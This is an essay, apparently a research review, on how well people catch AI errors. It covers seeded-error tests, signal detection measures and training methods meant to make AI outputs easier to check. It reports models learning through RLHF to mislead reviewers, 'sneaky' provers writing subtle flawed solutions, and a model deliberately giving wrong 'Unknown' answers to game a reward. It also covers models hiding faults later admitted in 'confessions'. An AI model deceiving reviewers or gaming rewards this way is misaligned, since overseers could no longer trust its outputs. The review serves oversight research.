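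When the cardiologist questioned the muscle ridges, AMIE withdrew the claim. That is better than GPT-4's tendency to defend its recommendations to consultants. But the withdrawal is informative only if AMIE also keeps its correct claims when a cardiologist wrongly objects, and the trial didn't test that.

### What reviewers could check

All of these reviewers had some information of their own, so access to it can't be enough:

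| Study | What the AI showed | What reviewers could check it against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | A suggested rating | The mammogram | Large drop with wrong advice at every level of experience |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Likely diagnoses, some with heatmaps | Symptoms, test results and chest X-ray | Accuracy 9 to 11 points below baseline with biased advice |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | A cancer risk and its interpretation | A written description of the images | Large drop for juniors, almost none for seniors |
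| Spitzer and colleagues | One diagnosis, a ranked list or reasoning | A short case description and scans | Agreement with wrong advice from 25% to 80% |
| O’Sullivan and colleagues | A full assessment and a chat | Test reports and the raw data | Fewer serious errors than without AI |

One possible explanation is how much work it takes to check the advice. To reject a wrong rating of a mammogram, a radiologist has to redo the whole task of reading it. A cardiologist can reject AMIE's claim about the muscle ridges just by looking in the report. The senior residents also had the findings in writing, and wrong risk estimates differed from right ones by at least 33 percentage points, so anyone who understood the findings could easily see the contradiction.

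The comparison is only suggestive. The studies differ in specialty, how they measured success and how often the AI was wrong. None gave some reviewers the raw data and withheld it from others. The first three used deliberately wrong advice, while the last two used the AI's own mistakes. AMIE's advice may also have been better than that in the other studies.

Access to evidence doesn't help every reviewer equally. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025) describes an AI that drafted discharge notes for six physicians to edit. An audit of 50 drafts found one fabricated detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians removed it, but the least experienced one left it in. The audit also found six omissions, but the physicians left out the same items 58% of the time when they wrote the notes without the AI, so most of those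 omissions were probably unimportant.

### From simulations to hospitals

Researchers plant errors to see what happens when advice is wrong, but they usually make it wrong much more often than a hospital would tolerate. Doctors in simulations also know that nobody will be harmed. In hospitals, the errors are real, but it's harder to find out which advice was right.

Doctors do accept wrong automated readings in practice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. Clinicians caught the other three quarters of the errors, a far better result than in the mammogram experiment, although the tasks are too different for a fair comparison.

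*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) reports that clinicians in live pilots seldom used AI-drafted replies to patients and edited nearly all of those they did use. They may have been correcting errors, shortening overlong drafts or discarding good replies. Rates of use and editing don't show which of these happened, just as override rates don't show how many drug warnings were valid.

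Large screening trials can measure how well screening distinguishes patients with cancer from those without it, because doctors eventually learn which patients had cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading of their mammograms or to reading with AI support. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Screening with AI therefore distinguished better between the two, finding more cancers without more false alarms. The AI also cut the reading workload by 44%.

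MASAI tested radiologists and AI as a combined system, so its main results don't show what radiologists did when the AI was wrong. They may have rejected its mistakes, or those mistakes may have been too rare to cancel out the benefit. Routine use could also weaken the skill reviewers need to disagree with the AI. The same review cites a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. After AI became routine, the rate at which doctors found adenomas without its help fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop, but a doctor who finds fewer adenomas without AI is also less likely to notice one that the AI misses.

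## Do seeded errors measure what matters?

Researchers rely on planted errors because hospital records rarely show how many of an AI's mistakes doctors missed. But people may respond differently to planted errors than to an AI's own, so an output format that does well in a test could still do badly in practice.

### Building the test

Suppose a company wants to compare two ways of presenting AI-written code changes. In format A, each claim about the code links to a test the reviewer can run. In format B, a banner warns that the AI may be wrong.

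The company starts by sorting the AI's past mistakes into types, such as wrong figures, broken requirements and missing cases. Without this step, it would probably plant whatever errors are easiest to invent. It then takes changes it knows are correct, plants an error in a copy of each, and confirms that the copy fails. It also keeps the correct versions, because it can measure wrong rejections only if reviewers see some correct outputs.

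In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind for AI systems that review scientific papers. They took 30 recent papers and made three faulty copies of each, usually with four errors per copy: one in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in a citation and one of a general kind. They graded the 357 errors as subtle, clear or blatant. For example, a subtle citation error slightly misquoted a value, while a blatant one reversed the cited paper's conclusion. They also gave the AI reviewers a clean copy of each paper to measure the rate of false alarms.

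Studies should randomize which changes each reviewer sees and in which format, so that each faulty change appears in format A for some reviewers and in format B for others. Otherwise one format may get the easier errors, as may have happened when researchers compared a flowchart, citations and a checklist for overseeing web agents.

For each change, the company records the reviewer's verdict, time and reason. A reviewer might reject the faulty retry loop because of its variable names. That would count as a correct rejection, but it wouldn't lead anyone to the double payment.

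The recorded reasons also make it possible to test credibility. A second person gets the change and the reason for rejecting it, without knowing who wrote the reason or whether the change is faulty, and has a few minutes to confirm the objection. An objection like "Run this test with two copies of the program" should pass, unlike "this looks fragile". The second person also needs to see reasons from wrong rejections, because otherwise they could get a perfect score by agreeing with everything.

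### Separating discrimination from suspicion

In the earlier example of a doctor who became more suspicious after a general warning, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice stayed at 35 percentage points. That gap is only a rough measure of discrimination. Psychologists more often use a formula from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject, and F is the share of correct outputs they reject. The inverse normal function, z, converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1.

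The formula assumes that every output arouses some amount of suspicion, and that these amounts form one bell curve for right outputs and another, equally wide, for wrong ones. Reviewers reject anything above their own threshold. d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Lowering the threshold raises both H and F but leaves d′ unchanged. A reviewer who rejects right and wrong outputs equally often has a d′ of zero.

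By this measure, the doctor's discrimination got worse after the warning. Before the warning, H was 40% and F was 5%, so d′ was 1.39. Afterwards, H was 60% and F was 25%, so d′ was 0.93.

Here are some invented results for the company's two formats, scaled to 1,000 outputs of which 50 are wrong:

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (H) | 60% | 75% |
| Right outputs rejected (F) | 10% | 30% |
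| d′ | 1.53 | 1.20 |
| Errors caught | 30 | 37.5 |
| Right outputs wrongly rejected | 95 | 285 |

Reviewers using format B catch 7.5 more bad outputs than those using format A, so B would look better in a study that counted only the errors caught. But they also reject 190 more good outputs, about 25 for each extra error caught. If reviewers using A were suspicious enough to reject 30% of good outputs, as B's reviewers do, the formula predicts that they would catch 84% of the bad ones. The credibility test could increase A's advantage. If second readers confirmed 90% of the correct rejections under A and 50% under B, A would produce 27 credible catches and B about 19.

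The format with the higher d′ isn't always the better choice, though. Suppose, as in the first example, that a wrong acceptance wastes 100 minutes and any rejection takes 20. Format A wastes 4,500 minutes per 1,000 outputs, not counting checking time, and format B wastes 7,700. If half the outputs were wrong, A would waste 27,000 minutes and B 23,000. B becomes the better choice once more than a quarter of the outputs are wrong, so an experiment with too many planted errors can recommend the wrong format even if it measures H and F perfectly.

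The formula also clarifies the results of the house-price experiment by Le and colleagues. People who saw the AI's answer and its evidence had a d′ of about 0.28, calculated from the group averages. Hiding the answer helped people catch many more errors, but mostly by making them more willing to disagree, and d′ fell to 0.11. Showing the evidence for all three price levels raised d′ to 0.61 because it helped people disagree when the AI was wrong.

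### Peer reviewers, auditors and baggage screeners

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent three papers to 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. They had planted nine major and five minor errors of method in each paper. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

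Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who rejected a paper identified this flaw, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject it. So up to four in ten of the reviewers who rejected a paper didn't report its most noticeable flaw, and their verdicts might have failed a credibility test.

Some of the reviewers received training between papers. According to a summary by ASAPbio, a non-profit that works on scientific publishing, they found more major errors than the control group soon afterwards, but the advantage was no longer apparent six months later. Training also made them more likely to recommend rejection. Because every test paper contained serious errors, the trial can't show whether trained reviewers would also have rejected sound papers more often.

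Auditors record their tests of a company's accounts in working papers, which more senior colleagues review. Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2010) summarise experiments that planted errors in these papers. Reviewers rarely found more than half of the errors, even in highly simplified tasks. Junior reviewers were better at finding mechanical errors, such as a wrong sum, while managers were better at finding conceptual ones, such as misreading a test result. Specialists in the client's industry caught 75% of the errors common in that industry. A firm that planted only arithmetic errors could therefore conclude that its junior reviewers were better overall than its managers.

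Having done the work may also help people review it. *The effect of off-site audit work on the judgment quality and development* reports that junior auditors who had first prepared basic audit tasks found more seeded mechanical errors than those who only reviewed. If an AI takes over the preparation, future reviewers may lack that experience.

In their own experiment, Gold and colleagues studied what auditors do after finding an error. Over 190 auditors considered a case in which they discovered a mistake after the official review. They were more willing to report it if their office treated mistakes as chances to learn than if it blamed people for them. They were also more willing to report their own mistake than a colleague's, but only in the blaming office. Both effects appeared for mechanical errors but not for conceptual ones.

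Most seeded-error tests leave out the difficulty of rejecting an output. A participant who finds a planted error has no reason to keep quiet about it, but an employee who finds a real one may have to embarrass a colleague or delay a release. The tests therefore mostly measure whether people can find errors. An experimenter could include the difficulty of rejection by making some participants write the correction or defend the objection to a sceptical manager.

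Airports routinely use planted targets. X-ray machines insert images of guns or explosives into pictures of real bags, and screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was fictitious. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) explains that many countries require this system, called threat image projection, and that screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training. A software company could similarly plant errors in code under review, provided it removed every one before the code went into use.

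The airport system measures performance, but it may also improve it. Planted threats make threats more common, and the same study tests whether similar planted targets help people find rare real ones. If they do, a company would have a good reason to keep planting errors in everyday work, but its results would then overstate how well reviewers perform when no errors are planted.

### Too many errors

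People miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner described this *prevalence effect* in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). In experiments on AI outputs, researchers often put errors in a third or a half of them, so reviewers may catch a larger share of the errors than they would if errors were rare.

The effect may occur because people who almost never find anything become reluctant to raise an alarm. Suppose reviewers using format A reject only 2% of right outputs at work, instead of the 10% they rejected in the experiment. With the same ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones (a d′ of 1.53), they would catch about 30% of wrong outputs instead of 60%, so the catch rate from the experiment would be twice the rate at work. People may also search less carefully when they expect to find nothing, which would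 lower d′ as well.

Researchers have a practical reason for planting so many errors. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the difference in d′ between formats A and B would need about 1,100 judgements per format if half of the outputs were wrong. If only 5% were wrong, it would need about 5,200. (Both figures assume that the judgements are independent, and several judgements from the same person usually aren't.)

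*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) suggests that people do relax when an AI makes fewer mistakes. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from a survey that had tested people's skills, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters had help from an AI that was right about 85% of the time, and others from one that was right about 75% of the time. These recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and had eight practice rounds with feedback.

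Dell'Acqua reports that recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application, followed its advice more automatically and were less accurate than recruiters with the worse AI. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, published by Harvard's HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua works, calls the results "clear and striking".

Recruiters with the worse AI were only slightly more accurate than those with the better one. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the published tables that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one. On a measure that also took account of recruiters' confidence, the difference between the two AI groups was only just statistically significant. Collins doubts that it would replicate but is more optimistic about the results for time and effort.

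Besides giving different percentages, the descriptions said the better AI had been performing "very well" and the worse one just "well", so it isn't clear what the recruiters were responding to. Those with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it. They may have put in less effort, but they still overrode too much good advice.

The evidence on effort matters most for a test of output formats. Reviewers who know that an AI is often wrong may examine its outputs more closely than they would at work, whichever format they see. A format that requires close reading would then look better than it is. One safeguard is to show each group of reviewers a different error rate, such as 5%, 20% or 50%, and check whether the same format performs best at every rate.

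### Too obvious, or the wrong kind

Planted errors can also be unrealistically easy to find. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) notes that the inserted threats sometimes look unrealistic because of visual artefacts or implausible scenarios. A screener could learn to recognise the artefacts, which a real gun wouldn't have. Participants can also become suspicious of the experiment, as one programmer did in the study of coding agents.

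However, people don't always correct an obvious error. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers an exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A list beside it showed which of the five answers were right. For some teachers, four answers were right, so the mark should have been 8. For others, only one was right, so it should have been 2. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had. They then gave their own marks, and the table shows how far these were from the fair mark on average:

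| Planted mark | From a colleague | From an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh by 3 points | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too generous by 3 points | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

When the mark was too harsh, the remaining error was 22% larger under the AI label, after adjusting for differences between teachers. The label made no significant difference when the mark was too generous, so an experiment seeded only with overly generous marks would have shown no sign that teachers defer more to AI.

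Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers saw the harsh AI as competent. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both cases. The comparison of labels is useful either way, because much of the planted error remained even when it came from a colleague. Without that group, researchers would have blamed the AI for deference that people also show to each other.

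The study doesn't show how well teachers tell wrong marks from right ones, because every mark was wrong. Some teachers may also have noticed the error and disagreed about the fair mark. Several wrote that they take illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances into account when grading. Experimenters need errors that reviewers would agree are errors, or they will count differences of opinion as missed errors.

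Even realistic seeded errors can give misleading results if their mix differs from that of real errors. When people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, they caught 82% of the mistyped digits but only 31% of the values that broke the reporting rules. A test with equal numbers of each would give a catch rate of about 57%. If nine out of ten real errors broke the rules, reviewers would catch only about 36% in practice. A format that made digits easier to compare might therefore score best on the test but make little difference in real use.

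To get the mix right, researchers need to know which errors occur naturally. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2025) used both natural and planted errors to test an AI checker on published AI papers. People examined 316 problems the checker reported and confirmed 263 (83.2%) as real mistakes. That figure doesn't measure how many mistakes the checker missed, so the researchers also planted 90 errors, and the checker caught 60% of them.

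*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* suggests estimating the natural mix of errors by scaling up the number found of each type. If a system catches only a tenth of some type, the estimate is ten times the number it found. Applying this method to the figures from Bianchi and colleagues gives an overall catch rate of about 62%, close to the 60% for planted errors. The two rates are close because the checker was about equally good at every type, catching from 54% of wrong cross-references to 67% of mathematical errors. The method cannot estimate how many errors there are of a type that no system catches, because there is nothing to multiply.

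A company can avoid some of this guesswork by testing reviewers with its AI's actual mistakes. When somebody finds a bug in code that reviewers had approved, the company can put the original change into a later test. Such a test still leaves out mistakes that nobody has found.

### Can AI reviewers stand in for people?

Language models are a tempting substitute for human reviewers because thousands of human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. Lijo ran 540 sessions in which AI systems wrote or checked financial briefs, at a total cost of $9.27 at list prices. An AI reviewer could look up any of nine figures in the original company filings. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes lost and each error that got through as ten hours lost, so checking all nine figures saved time overall if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

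The reviewer checked more when the stated error rate was higher, as the cost account predicts for people, but it nearly always checked either everything or nothing. When it read that 2% of drafts were wrong, it looked up nothing in three quarters of its reviews. At 5%, it checked every figure in just over half of them, and from 10% upwards it did so in all of them. It rarely made partial checks, even though they worked quite well. In sessions limited to a single lookup, it caught 32% of the planted errors because it was good at guessing which figure to check.

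When the AI reviewer looked up a figure that exposed an error, it corrected the error 20 out of 20 times. People are less reliable at this step. In the study of coding agents, some programmers produced evidence of a defect and didn't recognise it. An AI reviewer could therefore make a format look effective just because the format gets the evidence onto the screen.

Warnings also had an odd effect. In one condition, the instructions understated the error rate but told the reviewer to treat such claims as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, it noted that the stated error rate was unverified and then checked nothing. Some people might do the same, but Lijo stresses that the results are not direct evidence about people.

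The AI reviewer also had no deadline and no colleague to offend, and it lost nothing when an error got through. It followed written penalties, so an experiment like this can't measure how burdensome rejection is for a person. At most, it can show what a reviewer would do if that burden were known.

Lijo had planned to compare planted errors with natural ones, but the AI that wrote the drafts made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. Some planted errors were easier to catch than others. Across tests with different numbers of lookups, the reviewer caught 89% of figures taken from the wrong company and between 44% and 67% of the other types. The wrong-company figures left a visible duplicate in the brief.

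The choice of model can also change the result. In the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, three leading models given the same instructions differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they caught. Most systems had false-alarm rates below 10%. If a company used one of these models to compare formats, the results might reflect the choice of model more than the formats.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* found similar variation among systems available in the first half of 2026. The best caught 71 of the 100 planted errors and the worst 30. Systems that made more comments tended to catch more errors, and one made 704 comments on the ten papers. Nobody checked which comments were justified, so we can't calculate d′ or know how much of the ranking reflects a lower threshold for commenting.

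The models had caught nearly all of an earlier, easier set of errors, so the researcher made the test harder by deleting information from the papers as well as inserting mistakes. Between them, the systems caught 93 errors, and the seven that they all missed were omissions. In one paper, the deleted text said that the psychologists had reported all of their measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without that statement, a reader can't rule out that they tried several analyses and published only the one that worked. A careful reviewer would ask about this, but none of the systems flagged it.

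AI reviewers could miss the double payment in the retry loop for the same reason, since the note that comes with the code never mentions a second copy of the program. If a company chose its review format by testing only AI reviewers, and none of them noticed such an omission, every format would score zero on it, including one that would have prompted a person to ask about what was missing.

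## Can models be trained to be easy to reject?

A company that has measured how well reviewers catch its AI's errors could also train the AI on the results. The obvious method is to reward outputs that reviewers approve. Developers already do something close to this in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), where people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training makes outputs with high predicted ratings more likely.

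Rewarding a model for approval can make its errors more convincing, because reviewers approve some wrong outputs too. If a model is right 80% of the time, and reviewers accept 90% of its right outputs and 40% of its wrong ones, they approve 80% of its outputs overall. Raising approval to 84% earns the same reward whether the model becomes right 88% of the time or stays at 80% and makes its errors convincing enough that reviewers accept 60% of them.

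### What approval training did

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the harmful change in two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Reviewers had the passage and were given three minutes to judge the argument. One version of the training reward predicted people's verdicts on such arguments, and another predicted general preferences between chatbot answers. In the programming task, reviewers had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. The researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because reviewers in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

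| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |
| Verdicts that were mistaken, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |

Training barely made the models more accurate. Reviewers worked at least as hard on the programs written after training, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. Those programs were more tangled, so reviewers tested them instead of reading them, and wrong programs often passed every test a reviewer wrote. One passed all of its reviewer's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set. Reviewers of the faulty retry loop face much the same problem.

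Later work has weakened the reading result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that the reward model never received the passage. The model in training received only the beginning, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

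Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model that reasoned before answering, and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's accuracy had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the tests with people, so nobody knows whether the remaining errors had become more convincing.

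Even if they had, fewer errors might get through. Suppose accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, while the share of wrong answers that people accept rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment. Out of every 100 answers, people would accept about 20 wrong ones instead of 24, because there would be far fewer wrong answers to begin with.

A second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that cutting long texts is common in training, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. Withholding the passage is a reasonable way to model a rushed reviewer, but this doesn't explain why the model being trained should lack the text too.

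The programming result has held up better. The training setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept the general worry, and note that models trained on users' feedback have misled people in real products.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports that worry with a different measure. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, but the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead. The comparison measures the model's language, not how many errors people accepted.

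### Prover-verifier games

A model can learn to fool a fixed judge, so a developer could keep training the judge on the model's misleading outputs. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family this way on grade-school maths problems with known answers. A large model, the *prover*, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*, learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

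The game's two goals come from the theory of interactive proofs, which Zhang and colleagues adapted to fallible human reviewers. *Completeness* means that the prover, when trying to help, always produces a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. A verifier that rejects everything is sound but useless. Real models can only approximate either goal.

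Each round begins with the verifier, which gives every solution a score V. It trains on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong, and its loss is

loss = −log σ(V_right − V_wrong) + λV²

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and the term with λ, averaged over solutions, keeps scores near zero. The first term is 0.69 if both solutions get the same score, 0.13 if the right solution scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if the right solution scores 2 points lower.

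Then it is the prover's turn. An instruction assigns it a *helpful* role or an adversarial one, which Kirchner and colleagues call *sneaky*. In the sneaky role, it has to work a subtle flaw into the solution that changes the answer. The prover writes several solutions to each problem, and V′ is a solution's score minus the average for that batch. The most successful version of the game used these rewards:

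| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with an above-average score | V′ | −V′ |
| Wrong, with an above-average score | −V′ | V′ |
| Right or wrong, with an average score or lower | −1 | −1 |

In the next round, both models start again from their original state, but the verifier's training data now includes the prover's latest solutions, labelled right or wrong. A trick that worked in the previous round is therefore likely to fail.

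OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A sneaky solution from the first training round multiplied 9 by 5 and got 36. One from the third round found Shawna's age by multiplying Aliya's by 5 instead of 3, then did all the arithmetic correctly and got 75 for the father's age, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would miss the error.

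### Forty-five seconds per solution

To test whether people also found the solutions easier to check, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors up to 45 seconds to judge each one and collected 15,983 verdicts. Each person saw about equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so someone who rejected everything would have scored only about 50%. The wrong solutions in this main test were the models' own mistakes, not deliberately sneaky solutions.

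Kirchner and colleagues first trained a prover only to get the right answer. It solved many more problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors when judging these highly optimised solutions.

People judged solutions faster and more accurately from round to round of the game. By the end, they judged the helpful solutions about as well as those of the initial model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. The prover also solved many more problems than that model. The game therefore preserved legibility as the prover became more accurate, but didn't make solutions more legible than the initial model's.

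The sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge over the rounds. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month and who may have improved with practice or grown tired. Still, a company that trains a model this way also produces a mode that writes convincing errors, and would need to keep that mode away from users.

The verifier had to be much weaker than the prover, but not too weak. Training worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computation as the prover's. When it had used a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive filler. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor, and the verifier didn't get harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can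 more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though badly chosen training settings could also explain the failures.

### The legibility tax

The legible prover solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call the *legibility tax*. According to OpenAI, the legible prover's accuracy improved half as much as that of the prover trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives their final accuracies as about 60% and 80%, respectively.

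The legible model is much less accurate. Out of 100 solutions, it would get 40 wrong, compared with 20 for the other model. If people missed errors twice as often in the less legible solutions, roughly the same number would get through from each model, but reviewers would have to reject many more solutions from the legible one. Trading accuracy for legibility makes more sense where a wrong acceptance does far more damage than a rejection.

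The tax may have arisen only because the prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Kim and Lee split the work between two models. They trained a *solver* only for correctness, then froze it. They trained a *translator* to rewrite the solver's solution so that a small verifier could check it. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer, even if it was wrong. In its sneaky role, it received the true answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one.

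| Model | Correct on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and the difference in accuracy is one problem. The ordinary game may have done unusually badly here. Kim and Lee point out that its prover could not reason before writing its proof, which could be another cause of the tax.

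The rewritten solutions became shorter and more structured, but they weren't tested on people, so these changes may or may not make errors easier to see. *Legibility* also has no settled meaning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that some studies define it by whether a weak verifier can reject bad answers and others by whether a person can follow the reasoning. Meeting the second definition doesn't ensure that people will reject bad answers, because a reader can follow a smooth explanation and still miss its error.

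One weakness of the translator's reward is that when the solver was wrong, which was 43% of the time, a convincing faithful rewrite always lost fewer points than an unconvincing one. Rewrites that convinced the verifier more than average lost points in proportion to their score, which can't be more than about 1.7 standard deviations above average with four rewrites per problem. Less convincing ones lost a flat 2 points. A perfect verifier would reject both kinds, but a person might not. For human reviewers, the translator should earn more when a wrong answer looks wrong.

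### Training for honest confidence

A model can also learn to state how likely it is to be wrong. Ordinary training for correctness discourages this, because a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q with each answer and used the reward

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, the model earns 0.09 on average by saying 30% and loses 0.27 by saying 90%. When it states its true chance p, the average reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

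On the kind of question used in training, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.21 compared with 0.46, so a reviewer working in a field unlike the training questions would still get poor confidence estimates.

The confidence also has to differ between right and wrong answers. If one right and one wrong answer were drawn at random from the training task, the right one would have the higher confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This gives reviewers some help in deciding what to check first.

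Small changes to the reward can teach a model to give wrong answers on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tried doubling the squared penalty. If a model has probability p of being right and honestly reports that as its confidence, its average reward is then 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below one half. The model does better in those cases by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which has a reward of zero.

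A small model learned that it could answer "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. On hard questions in one dataset, it was right 9.6% of the time, compared with 21.0% after training for correctness alone and 20.3% with the original penalty. Its accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of maths problems but hardly changed on an easier set. When Tan and colleagues rewarded only calibration, accuracy was close to zero everywhere, which would make a model useless even if its confidence were perfectly calibrated.

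*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the combined reward by also using the confidence estimates a model writes during its reasoning. The final estimate could then reflect low confidence in a particular step.

In 2025, OpenAI trained a model to follow its main answer with a "confession", a separate written account of any faults, including whether it had followed its instructions. OpenAI rewarded the confession only for honesty and kept that reward separate from the one for the main answer, so admitting to a shortcut didn't reduce the model's reward. In tests, a version of GPT-5 often admitted to faults it had hidden in its main answer, and the training modestly increased how often it did so.

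A confession such as "I never ran the test with two copies" would give the reviewer of the retry loop something to check. But the confession would leave this out if the model's reasoning never covered a second copy. Confessions also need to be tested on good outputs, because if a model lists possible faults in every output, its confessions give reviewers no reason to reject one output over another.

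### A proposed objective

None of these methods directly rewards a model for helping reviewers reject wrong outputs and accept right ones without spending too long. The following proposed objective combines parts of them.

A company would start with a solver trained for correctness and then freeze it, as Kim and Lee did. For each task, it would collect one right and one wrong answer from the solver's own attempts, planting errors if the solver made too few. A second model, the writer, would present each answer without changing it or being told whether it was right. Different reviewers would see the right and wrong answers, and each would accept or reject the one they saw. The writer would earn 1 point for each correct verdict and lose 1 for each mistaken one, with a further deduction for the time reviewers took.

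Leaving time aside, the average reward is H − F, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject minus the share of right ones. Here are three invented ways of writing, with equal numbers of right and wrong outputs:

| | Wrong rejected (H) | Right rejected (F) | Approved overall | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each claim linked to a test | 60% | 10% | 65% | 0.50 |
| A warning on every output | 75% | 30% | 47.5% | 0.45 |
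| A persuasive defence of every output | 30% | 2% | 84% | 0.28 |

Training for approval would favour the persuasive defence, while the proposed reward would favour the linked tests. Keeping the solver fixed also matters, because a model that both chose the answer and wrote it up could earn full marks with absurd answers that every reviewer rejected, much as Tan and colleagues' model did with "Unknown".

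Human reviewers couldn't supply all the verdicts needed for training. Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 questions, and reviewing four outputs for each, at ten minutes per review, would take more than 13,000 hours. Other models would have to replace most of the reviewers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes such judges as fragile, because they can favour irrelevant features such as length and a single token can cause a wrong verdict.

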